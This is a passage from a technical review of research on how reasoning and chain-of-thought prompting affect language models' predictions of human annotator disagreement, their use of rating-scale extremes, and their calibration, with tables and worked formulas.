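The 18% comes from a strict test. The model-by-model scores show that a reasoning-trained model had to beat the better of its chat partner's direct and chain-of-thought results. On contested items, reasoning-trained models did about as well as chat models given the direct prompt, winning 25 of 50 comparisons, but they fell behind chat models given the chain-of-thought prompt, winning only 11.

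Chain-of-thought prompts also seemed to help chat models mostly when the prompt contained no examples. On contested items, these prompts won 24 of 25 comparisons without examples but only 11 of 25 with them. Adding five examples with their human shares brought direct answers slightly closer to the annotators, from an average distance of 0.260 to 0.243, but moved chain-of-thought answers further away, from 0.211 to 0.238. However, Ni and colleagues found no significant result within either type of prompt that contradicted their overall findings.

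To test longer reasoning, the researchers replaced the marker that ends a model's thinking with the word "Wait" once or twice. One extension significantly improved the distance on random items, with better results in 65% of 40 comparisons. On contested items, neither one extension (60%) nor two (57.5%) made a significant difference.

### Why the request to consider disagreement matters

The success of chain-of-thought prompts here is compatible with the narrowing in earlier experiments. When a model labels the council comment itself, it argues for a label in its trace and usually ends by naming one. When it forecasts a split, it discusses how people might read the comment and ends with a number. Even if the model is almost certain that the number should be 0.4, its forecast is still a 60–40 split.

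The chain-of-thought prompt encouraged this kind of discussion. The template that Ni and colleagues published requires the model to focus its reasoning on "the clarity or ambiguity of the post's content", so the benefit may not carry over to ordinary labelling prompts.

*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* tested part of this effect with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B by removing a prompt line that told it to think about annotators' different perspectives. The prompt still requested the distribution of their answers. Without the line, forecasts became about 3% worse for sarcasm and irony and 9% worse for inference between sentences, but did not change for paraphrases. The line helped only a little when the model already had to predict a distribution.

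### Stated shares and repeated answers

The 98.3% win rate for stated shares partly reflects the different question in the sampling prompts. A model that always correctly names the most likely human label gives the same answer in every sample, even on an item where annotators split 60–40.

The sampled results still show that reasoning can make repeated answers more varied. With Llama-3.3-70B and no examples, the average distance on contested items was 0.467 for direct answers and 0.403 for chain-of-thought answers. If 40% of annotators are in the minority, ten identical answers are off by 0.4 when they match the majority and by 0.6 when they do not. A model that almost never changed its answer would therefore score about 0.467. Chain-of-thought traces probably led to different labels more often, as expected if the direct answers were already concentrated on one label. For the 8-billion-parameter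 model, the distance instead rose from 0.319 with direct answers to 0.368 with chain-of-thought.

Reasoning-trained models beat chat models on F1 in 62.5% of comparisons when predictions came from sampled answers, but in only 36% when the models stated the share of annotators choosing each label. Ni and colleagues suggest that reasoning-trained models are better suited to questions with one definite answer than to questions about proportions.

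*Sample What You Say* (2026) tries to close the gap between the two read-outs by training a model to give repeated answers that follow the distribution it states. A reward for correct answers cannot teach this, because every label with nonzero probability in the target distribution is a valid draw.

### Does training on single answers explain the deficit?

Ni and colleagues think reasoning-trained models do worse on contested items because their training rewards one correct answer, mostly in mathematics and coding. In their view, this makes the models focus on the objective parts of a prompt and respond as if the annotation guidelines determined the correct label and everyone would apply them in the same way.

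The evidence for this account comes from 40 posts in the hate-speech corpus, half contested and half near-unanimous. The researchers chose posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave very different forecasts, then read the reasoning. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines, while V3's considered people with different backgrounds. V3's forecast implied more disagreement than R1's in 87.5% of cases. For example, R1's reasoning on a post mocking "the left" was that it did not attack a protected group, while V3's was that people on the left might take offence.

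These readings support a difference in style between the two models, but they are weak evidence about its cause because the posts were extreme cases and the prompts differed. Ni and colleagues write that both kinds of model received exactly the same prompt, but their appendix shows that only the chat model's chain-of-thought prompt included the field about clarity and ambiguity. That field could have made V3 discuss more points of view.

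Predicting more disagreement also does not always make a forecast more accurate. V3's approach worked better on contested posts, while R1's worked better on the random set, where people agreed more often. The chat models relied on superficial cues such as capital letters. No annotator labelled a post reading "DEFEND EUROPA" hateful, but a chat model predicted that 60% would, and its reasoning-trained counterpart predicted 30%.

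The inspected pair is also a poor example of the deficit it is meant to explain. On contested items, DeepSeek-R1 beat the better of V3's two results in 5 of 10 comparisons, twice by only 0.001. The four smaller reasoning models, which learned from R1's traces, won 4 of 40. R1 is the model in the study that developers trained directly by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the effect of that training should be at least as clear in R1 as in the smaller models. Imitation of R1's traces, small model size or both may account for much of the low overall win rate of 18%.

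Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *SHALA-LLM*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to state a distribution over labels, and changed only the reward. One version rewarded probability on the majority label, and the other rewarded closeness to the annotators' full distribution of labels, with more weight on contested items. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the annotators', where lower is better.

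| Dataset | No extra training | Majority-label reward | Full-split reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (inference) | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.181 |
| MSP-Podcast (emotion in speech) | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.544 |
| GoEmotions (emotion in text) | 0.681 | 0.542 | 0.465 |

On ChaosNLI, the majority-label reward raised accuracy from 60% to 70% but moved the model's stated distributions further from the annotators'. The full-split reward raised accuracy to 77% and brought the distributions closer. Training on single answers can therefore make forecasts of disagreement worse, although the majority-label reward brought the model closer to the annotators on both emotion datasets. The untrained model was so far from the annotators on those datasets that learning their most common answer may have helped more than any loss of spread hurt.

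Wu and colleagues trained on the labelling tasks themselves, so their experiment does not show that training on mathematics has the same effect. It does suggest that the reward matters more than reinforcement learning as such. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from single human votes. It trains a model to state the probability that a person will prefer one of two answers, and one of its rewards uses the Brier score. If a share $h$ of people prefer that answer and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

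$$h(1-q)^2 + (1-h)q^2 = (q-h)^2 + h(1-h)$$

This is lowest when $q = h$. The model can therefore learn to output the true share even from one vote per training item, provided that the reward depends on the probability it outputs and not just on its choice.

### Small classifiers trained on human splits

Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, to predict the share of annotators who would answer yes. These models output the share directly and write no reasoning. They learned from 2,000 items each for hate speech and emotion, and 1,250 for chatbot preferences. The table compares their variance correlations with those of the large models, which are averaged over the five sizes and come from prompts without examples.

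| Task | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Reasoning-trained | ModernBERT | DeBERTa-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.374 | 0.426 | 0.554 |
| Positive emotion | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.336 |
| Negative emotion | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.530 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.249 | 0.289 |

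DeBERTa beat the best individual large model on hate speech and all three emotion tasks. Training on the splits among human annotators improved results much more than changing between the three reasoning settings did.

The preference task shows why one measure is not enough. ModernBERT's variance correlation on this task is almost zero, so it had learned nothing useful about which comparisons divide people. Yet on contested comparisons its average distance from the annotators was only 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best large model. Its forecasts were probably close to 0.5, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores well on contested test sets. On random preference items, both small classifiers were further from the annotators than the average large model was.

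On contested hate-speech posts, the small classifiers did worse than the best large model, with distances of 0.246 and 0.256 compared with 0.170. Most posts in such a dataset are not hateful, so a classifier trained on a random sample may learn to predict low shares too often.

Larger language models were not consistently better at predicting strong disagreement. Performance rose with size in 87% of 30 settings for the majority label, but in only 57% for distance on contested items. Putting five examples in the prompt also worked less well than training on thousands of items. The examples usually improved forecasts for hate speech but worsened them for chatbot preferences and ambiguous emotion.

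### Spending more computation on each item

The Learning With Disagreements competition (LeWiDi-2025) tested forecasts of annotators' answers on four tasks: sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6, paraphrase ratings from −5 to 5, yes-or-no irony labels, and inference labels. The BoN Appetit team used Qwen3-32B, without extra training, to produce ten forecasts per item, each with its own reasoning. They then tried two ways of combining or choosing between the forecasts.

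Averaging takes the mean of the ten stated distributions. In Best-of-N selection, a second model grades each reasoning step as great, okay or bad, and only the forecast with the highest share of great steps is kept. The team also calculated how well a perfect selector would do if it could see the human labels. The table gives distances to the annotators on the competition's training items, where lower is better.

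| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Best of ten, chosen by a model | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best of ten, chosen with the human labels | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Averaging reduced the distance by 8% to 9% on every task. Some improvement was almost certain for mathematical reasons. For the Manhattan distance, with $h_k$ the human share for label $k$ and $q_k^{(n)}$ the share in forecast $n$,

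$$\sum_k \left|h_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_k^{(n)}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k \left|h_k - q_k^{(n)}\right|$$

The average forecast is never further from the annotators than the individual forecasts are on average, and the same holds for the Wasserstein distance. Averaging helps when the errors cancel. If people split evenly over whether a reply is ironic, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 are each off by 0.2, but their average is exactly right. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 are both too high, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

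Averaging therefore helps most where the forecasts differ. It achieved 46% of the improvement possible with perfect selection on the fifth of paraphrase items whose forecasts varied most, but only 9% on the fifth whose forecasts varied least. Averaging also broadens the forecast only where the traces disagree. Mixing every forecast with an even split broadened them all but did not bring them closer to the annotators.

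Best-of-N selection made almost no difference, although the same method raised the share of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems. The team noticed that the model's reasoning steps were often too vague to grade, and that it wrote about ten times as much on hard mathematics problems as on these tasks. They blame training that focuses on mathematics and logic, but did not test this explanation.

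Grading the reasoning may also be a poor way to choose a forecast. Two traces can both contain good reasoning about a sarcastic reply and still lead to different predicted splits, so the trace with the higher grade need not have the better forecast. The scores for perfect selection probably exaggerate what a better grader could achieve. Many items have only four to six annotators, so the closest of ten forecasts will sometimes match their split by luck.

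The team used majority voting for another task in the competition, predicting each annotator's own label. The model made ten predictions for each annotator, and the team kept the most common one. This reduced the error rate from 43% to 40% on irony and from 32% to 30% on inference, with little or no change on the two rating scales. Always guessing each annotator's most frequent label did better than majority voting on irony, with an error rate of 30%, and on sarcasm.

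In the final ranking for predicted distributions, averaging came fifth out of 15 entries, two of which were simple baselines. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports that the top three systems all predicted individual annotators' labels first, then combined them into a distribution. The winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model trained on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement, then on each competition dataset. It was also given examples of each annotator's past labels. Removing those examples made its predictions much worse, but demographic details hardly mattered.

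Past labels also worked well with less training. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) put ten of each annotator's earlier labels in the prompt and came second. A BERT-based system came third overall and had the lowest distances on the two smallest datasets, paraphrase and inference. All three systems also used the annotators' written explanations on those datasets. Every annotator in the test sets also appeared in the training data, so the rankings do not show how well these methods would predict disagreement among new annotators.

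## Whether reasoning moves judgements to the ends of a scale

After writing a single reasoning trace, a model usually puts more of its probability on one label, as the judges' narrower score distributions showed. A stronger claim is that reasoning also makes a model choose the end categories more often, so that it labels more comments "harmful" or "not harmful" and fewer "borderline". There is much less evidence on this claim, and some of it suggests the opposite.

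### Prompts that commit to an answer at each stage

Reasoning could produce end labels by splitting a judgement into smaller questions and settling them one at a time. Suppose a moderation prompt asks whether a comment is offensive and, if so, whether it is severe. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on the first question and 0.60 on the second. Multiplying these out gives 0.45 for not offensive, 0.22 for offensive but not severe, and 0.33 for severe. If the model settles each question on its more likely answer, it labels the comment severe, even though "not offensive" is the most probable label.

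| Label | Answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not offensive | 0.45 |
| Mild | Offensive, not severe | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 |
| Severe | Offensive, severe | 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 |

If the model takes the more likely answer each time, it answers "yes" twice and outputs "severe", which has a probability of only 0.33. The most likely label is "none", at 0.45, but the model rules it out when it chooses "offensive".

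Let $p$ be the probability of "offensive" and $q$ the probability of "severe" given "offensive". The committed chain outputs "severe" whenever both are above 0.5. In the full distribution, "severe" is the most likely label only if $q$ is above 0.5 and

$$pq > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

At $q = 0.60$ the threshold is 0.625, so the chain picks the wrong label for any $p$ between 0.5 and 0.625.

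More stages can make the error worse. Suppose a prompt asks whether a rating on a five-point scale is above 1, then above 2, and so on, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 each time. A chain that commits to the more likely answer at each stage ends at 5, which has a probability of 0.60⁴, or 0.13, even though a rating of 1 has a probability of 0.40.

Committing at each stage can also lead to the lowest label or the middle one, depending on the order of the questions and the probabilities. If the prompt asks "severe?" first, the same distribution gives "yes" a probability of only 0.33, so the model answers "no". "Mild" has 0.22 of the remaining 0.67, about a third, so the chain outputs "none". If $q$ were 0.40 in the original order, the chain would output "mild", the middle label, even though "none" would still be the most likely.

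The distortion comes from taking the most likely answer at each stage, not from the stages themselves. A model that samples each answer at temperature 1 outputs the three labels at exactly the rates in the table. At temperature 0.5, the rates become 0.40 for "none", 0.18 for "mild" and 0.41 for "severe". An ordinary trace could have the same effect if an early sentence calls the comment offensive and the rest builds on it, but only to the extent that the model writes that sentence more often than it would at temperature 1.

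Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, used prompts that work in stages to have models label sentences from TED talks. The model first decided whether a sentence was evaluative. If it answered yes, it then classified the evaluation as one of feelings, of people's behaviour, or of things. One of the three prompts tested for this second stage also used chain-of-thought. On a sample labelled by a trained linguist, the first stage had an F1 of 0.79, so the model dropped some evaluative sentences or let through some that were not evaluative. The types have no order, so this method cannot push labels to the end of a scale, but it discards uncertainty in the same way as the worked example.

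Asking the question in stages could also make models choose "neutral" more often. NormAd-ETI contains 2,615 short stories about everyday etiquette in 75 countries. Each story is paired with a social norm and labelled "yes" (acceptable), "no" (unacceptable) or "neutral" (the norm does not apply). Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, gave seven models the usual single question and also asked them separately whether the norm applied and whether the action followed it.

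They did not chain the two questions. When the prompt named only a country, however, Mistral-7B answered "does not apply" for 91% of the stories whose norm did apply. This suggests that a staged prompt that first asked whether the norm applies would lead the model to label nearly all of these stories "neutral". When asked the single question, the seven models gave that label to only 6% of such stories on average.

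### Likelihood ratings from 0 to 100

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that reasoning-trained models favour the ends of a scale. Its dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 items, each of which pairs a situation with a possible effect. For example, one item pairs a drought with crops perishing, and another pairs the same drought with water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each effect from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning-trained models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each item 30 times. People and models had the same guide to the scale, in which 50 meant a "totally even chance" and 85 to 94 meant "highly likely".

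The human ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. The models' ratings clustered near the bottom and top, rarely indicating a medium likelihood. GPT-5 showed this tendency least, but it also seldom gave ratings in the very middle. The models' median ratings were close to the human medians for effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but not for effects in between.

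The human ratings in the middle reflect more than noise. When 30 new people rated a sample of 30 items, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. The middle medians also don't seem to come from two opposed groups, because a statistical test found no item whose ratings clearly formed more than one cluster. However, people disagreed most about these items, and they did not closely agree on a medium likelihood for any item.

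The models' ratings also varied less between runs than people's ratings varied from person to person. For Gemini 3 this was true of all 210 items, and the other models almost never varied more than people did. Kamath and colleagues tried higher temperatures, but many runs turned into endless random text before the variation reached human levels. Giving the model a different persona for each run had little effect. Pooling all the models' ratings brought them closer to the human distribution, but ratings from a new group of people were closer still.

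These results support two of the three meanings of "extreme". Ratings were more often near 0 or 100, which is use of the ends in a loose sense, and they varied less between runs. On this scale, a rating near an end also implies concentration, because a rating of 95 means a probability of 0.95 that the effect happens.

However, this comparison is between models and people, not between the same model with and without reasoning. The closest test is a follow-up on 30 items, in which Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort. For Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were budgets of 512 and 4,096 thinking tokens. The median rating did not differ significantly between the two settings for any item or model.

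That result makes it unlikely that longer reasoning has a large effect on these ratings, but it is little evidence of how reasoning compares with no reasoning. If a model chooses its rating early in the trace, as models often did with their answers to problems with one correct answer, low effort would already produce the full effect. With 30 ratings per setting, the test could also have missed small shifts.

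Kamath and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 30 items. At low and medium effort, its output was always ten tokens long, with no reasoning summary, yet it typically gave the same rating in all 30 runs. At high effort, about 20% of its responses came with a reasoning summary, and its ratings varied slightly more. The researchers left Opus out of their main analysis because they could not tell how the system had decided whether to reason. A single model with an unclear setting is weak evidence, but it shows that a model's ratings can vary very little between runs without a written reasoning trace.

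Listing alternatives in a reasoning trace evidently does not guarantee a rating in the middle of the scale. Kamath and colleagues read 100 traces and found that 90 included alternatives. For example, when the situation was a flat bicycle tyre and the effect was that the owner pumped air into it, Kimi K2's trace included the possibility that the owner might replace the tyre or take the bicycle to a shop. Most models also wrote longer traces for items on which people disagreed more.

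### Explaining a moral verdict before giving it

A more direct test changes only the order of the verdict and the explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Blaming only the narrator or only the other party is roughly like choosing one end of a scale, with shared blame and no blame in between.

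| Prompt | Verdicts that blame one party alone |
|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | 67.2% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 71.0% |
| Same instructions moved to the system prompt | 78.8% |

Explaining first therefore led to slightly fewer one-sided verdicts, the opposite of what the stronger claim predicts. Each percentage appears to come from 400 verdicts on 100 unaltered stories, so the 3.8-point difference is about 15 verdicts. Roughly 91 of the 400 verdicts changed when the order changed, so a net change of 15 could be chance. Moving the instructions to the system prompt (the part of the input that holds a model's general instructions) increased one-sided verdicts by about twice as much, although it added no reasoning.

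Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that verdicts of shared or no blame rose from 15.2% to 20.5% when the explanation came first. These figures do not fit the others. If 67.2% of verdicts blamed one party and almost none declined to judge, about a third must have blamed everyone or no one. The 20.5% may cover only one of those two categories. Either way, the shift is away from one-sided blame.

Asking for a label affected the judgements more than the order did. When the models received only the story, without instructions, they usually offered advice. A separate model sorted these replies into the same categories. It found no verdict in 21% of them, and the share blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Human annotators agreed only moderately on how to sort such replies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

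The same study offers little support for the idea that reasoning makes verdicts less variable. Four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B) changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the prompt changed. The ordinary models changed 22% to 28% of their verdicts between any two of the three structured prompts in the table. In some traces, the model rechecked its verdict against the facts or considered another reading. When it did so under all three prompts, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Different models tended to recheck the same stories, so difficult stories probably caused both the rechecking and the disagreement.

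Few of a model's moral verdicts change when its thinking mode is turned on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports the share of 100 scenarios in which the majority of three yes-or-no verdicts changed.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
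| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes may be noise, because repeated runs of the same setting also gave different verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The comparison is also weaker for Claude, which wrote only a sentence or two of reasoning on average, and for Gemini, whose "off" setting still allowed minimal thinking. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the results cannot show whether reasoning moves judgements away from the middle of a scale. They do suggest that a model reaches the same verdict on most of these scenarios with reasoning on or off.

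### Ratings that avoid the ends

In other tasks, models use the ends of the scale too little. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 clock drawings, which are commonly used to screen for cognitive impairment. Scores ran from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), with about 100 drawings for each score. All the models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many scores in between, especially 1s and 4s.

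The difficulty of the task does not fully explain this. An image classifier trained on human scores was within one point of the right score about as often as GPT-5 (91% of drawings against 92%), but its scores were spread over the scale much like the human ones. GPT-5's scores still bunched towards the middle when the researchers gave it five example drawings for every score, and when they removed the clinical terms from the prompt in another test.

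GPT-5 rarely gave intermediate likelihoods on ProbCOPA, but it avoided the highest and lowest scores for clock drawings. A single model can evidently lean in opposite directions on different tasks, although the settings also differed. The study by Zhang and colleagues shows that models built to reason do not always favour the ends of a scale. It does not show that reasoning moves scores towards the middle, because the amount of reasoning was not varied.

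A model can also avoid one end of a scale while using the other freely. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (2026), Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). About 60% received a 3, and almost none received a 1. The researchers then told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. It gave a 1 to only 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%, while its use of the top two ratings increased. Rating five executives in one prompt raised the share of 1s to only 0.8%. Adding the 1s and 5s together would hide this pattern, so a study of how often models use the ends of a scale should report each end separately.

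Models may also give particular numbers more often than others, wherever those numbers fall on the scale. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. For fear of immigration in survey answers, its most common rating was 6. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10. Licht and colleagues think patterns learned in training are the likely cause. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

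Models tend to give a few numbers much more often than others, which complicates any measure of how often they use the end categories. If a prompt shifts a model's most common high rating from 8 to 9, its use of the top category jumps, even if its judgement of the texts barely changes. The model wrote no reasoning before giving these direct ratings, so ratings can bunch on a few numbers without it.

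Part of the problem may arise when a model turns its internal activity into a written digit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, tested models that sort images into ordered classes, such as age groups and stages of diabetic eye disease. A linear readout of the models' internal activity was 16 to 77 percentage points more accurate than the digits the models wrote. The readout was trained on labelled examples and the models were not, so some of the gap may exist because the readout learned how people apply each scale. Still, a model that gives a wrong rating may have the information needed to give the right one.

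### The same model with and without reasoning on other labels

Ordered labels with a neutral class offer the best chance of cleanly testing whether reasoning moves judgements to the ends of a scale. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) had seven models sort Amazon reviews into five classes, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive", with thinking on and off. They compared the two settings for each model without examples and with the number of examples that worked best. Thinking improved F1 in 6 of the 14 comparisons and lowered it in 8. Without examples, thinking raised Magistral-24B's F1 from 66.1% to 78.3% and lowered Granite 3.3-2B's from 74.1% to 63.9%.

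F1 does not show which way the labels moved. A model that calls "positive" reviews "strongly positive" can have the same F1 as one that makes the reverse mistake, although only the first overuses the ends of the scale. To test the claim directly, one could count how often each model chose the two "strongly" labels in each mode and compare the counts with the human labels.

The traces Huang and Wang read suggest reasoning can also make a judgement less extreme. When models had to label film reviews as either positive or negative, they often hedged over small complaints in clearly positive reviews, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally switched to "negative" as a result. On a five-point scale, the same hedging might turn "strongly positive" into "positive", but Huang and Wang did not measure this.

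The NormAd results show that models can underuse a neutral label even when they write no reasoning. The table gives the share of truly neutral stories that the models labelled neutral. Each prompt included either the specific social rule, a country and an abstract value, or only a country.

| Model | Reasoning | Rule | Country and value | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Always on | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
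| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of seven models | Mostly off | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Gemini, the only model whose reasoning the researchers could not turn off, recognised more neutral stories than any other model when the rule was visible. But it differs from the others in more than reasoning and is one of the two strongest models, so reasoning need not be the cause. The prompt could also explain the low figures in the last column. A story is neutral because its paired rule does not apply, and a prompt that names only a country does not include that rule.

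Singh, Pathak and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna and the small open model Gemma-4B write a short rationale before answering. One large change was in Gemma's judgement of whether a visible rule applied. Without a rationale, it said "does not apply" 56 percentage points more often for unacceptable actions than for acceptable ones, although the rules applied equally to both. With a rationale, the gap shrank to 15 points, but Gemma's two runs used different software, which may have contributed. The researchers describe the other changes as modest. By comparison, adding a sentence that permitted the neutral answer without defining it raised the average in the "rule" column from 0.47 to 0.66.

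Models also do poorly on the middle of the scale when predicting survey answers. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes models trained to reason about how particular people answered questions in the American National Election Studies. For every person, the models were worst at recognising "neutral" answers. This study also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, so the weakness could come from the reasoning, the training, or the difficulty of predicting when someone will have no clear opinion.

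Reasoning can also move labels in a consistent direction unrelated to the ends of a scale. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compares how 40 open reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", in most cases with thinking on and off in the same model. If all the councillors voted for a plan, "some councillors voted for it" is literally true, but most listeners would take "some" to mean "not all". Thinking shifted 30 of the 40 models towards the literal reading. A researcher who asked these models to rate statements as true or false might see a large change in the labels, caused by a different interpretation of the words rather than a preference for extreme answers.

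*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence of concentration. It fits a statistical model to language models' choices, with one parameter for how consistently they choose the option they value more and another for their aversion to risk. A chain-of-thought prompt generally made choices more deterministic, but it did not consistently make the models more or less risk-averse. The prompt also strengthened the influence of the order of the options in most of the models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Choices may therefore have become more deterministic partly because the models favoured options in a particular position.

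*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examines social bias, such as a preference for one gender or religion over another. When models had to choose between two options, a chain-of-thought prompt significantly strengthened their preferences and made the results vary less between wordings of the prompt. The stronger preferences support concentration. The second result supports lower variation only loosely, because the researchers changed the wording rather than repeating the same prompt. When the models judged each case separately, chain-of-thought made little difference on most of the tests. Most labelling tasks present one text at a time, so the results for separate judgements are more relevant to a moderator or survey researcher.

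## What reasoning does to calibration

A model that gives a label a probability of 0.97 is overconfident only if such labels are right less than 97% of the time. Reasoning that concentrates probability on one label can therefore improve or damage calibration, depending on whether accuracy rises with confidence.

### Expected calibration error

Most studies of this question report the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

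$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model labels 100 comments and its confidence falls into three of the bins.

| Confidence | Comments | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of comments |
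|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.115. Over all 100 comments, average confidence is 0.815 and accuracy is 0.74, a difference of 0.075. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in the first bin does not cancel overconfidence in the other two. The ECE can never be smaller than the overall difference.

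A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. If the model reported 0.74 for each of 100 comments and got 74 right, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which 26 labels were wrong. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

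ECE also changes with accuracy. A model that always reports 0.95 has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.15 when it is right 80% of the time, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ECE tended to fall as accuracy rose in four reasoning-trained models tested on five question sets. The correlation between accuracy and ECE ranged from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Reasoning may therefore lower a model's ECE just by making the model more accurate.

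### Right about the label, wrong about the people

Mei and colleagues note that the usual definition of calibration assumes every question has one correct answer. In a labelling task, this is normally the hard label. The definition therefore ignores disagreement among annotators, as in Ni and colleagues' example of a model that is certain of a 60–40 majority label. Suppose annotators split 60–40 between two labels on each of 100 comments, and two models pick the majority label every time.

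| Probability given to the majority label | ECE against the majority label | ECE against one random annotator per comment | Distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the total variation distance, and the ECE against random annotators is the value expected over many comments. The model that perfectly matches the distribution of annotators' labels looks badly underconfident when measured against the majority label.

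Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. Suppose 45% of all potential annotators would label the council comment "borderline", 35% "not harmful" and 20% "harmful". "Borderline" would then get the most votes in about 86% of new groups of 100 annotators. A forecaster who knew these shares would report 86% confidence that "borderline" is the hard label and predict that 45% of people would choose it. A prompt with only the question "how confident are you?" doesn't specify which number the model should give.

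Calibration against individual annotators does not guarantee that a model matches the human split on each comment either. Suppose a model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.70 on every comment, but the share of people who choose that label is 55% for half the comments and 85% for the other half. Across all comments, a random annotator chooses "harmful" 70% of the time, so the ECE is zero even though the model's probability differs from the human share by 0.15 on every comment.

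The studies of reasoning and confidence evaluate models against fixed answers, so even when they find that reasoning improved calibration, the model's probabilities may not have moved closer to the spread of human labels.

### Answer tokens, self-reports and agreement between samples

The clearest evidence of harm concerns the probabilities of the answer tokens. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four vision-language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The models identified pet breeds, answered everyday-knowledge questions about photographs, and worked on exam questions and visual mathematics.

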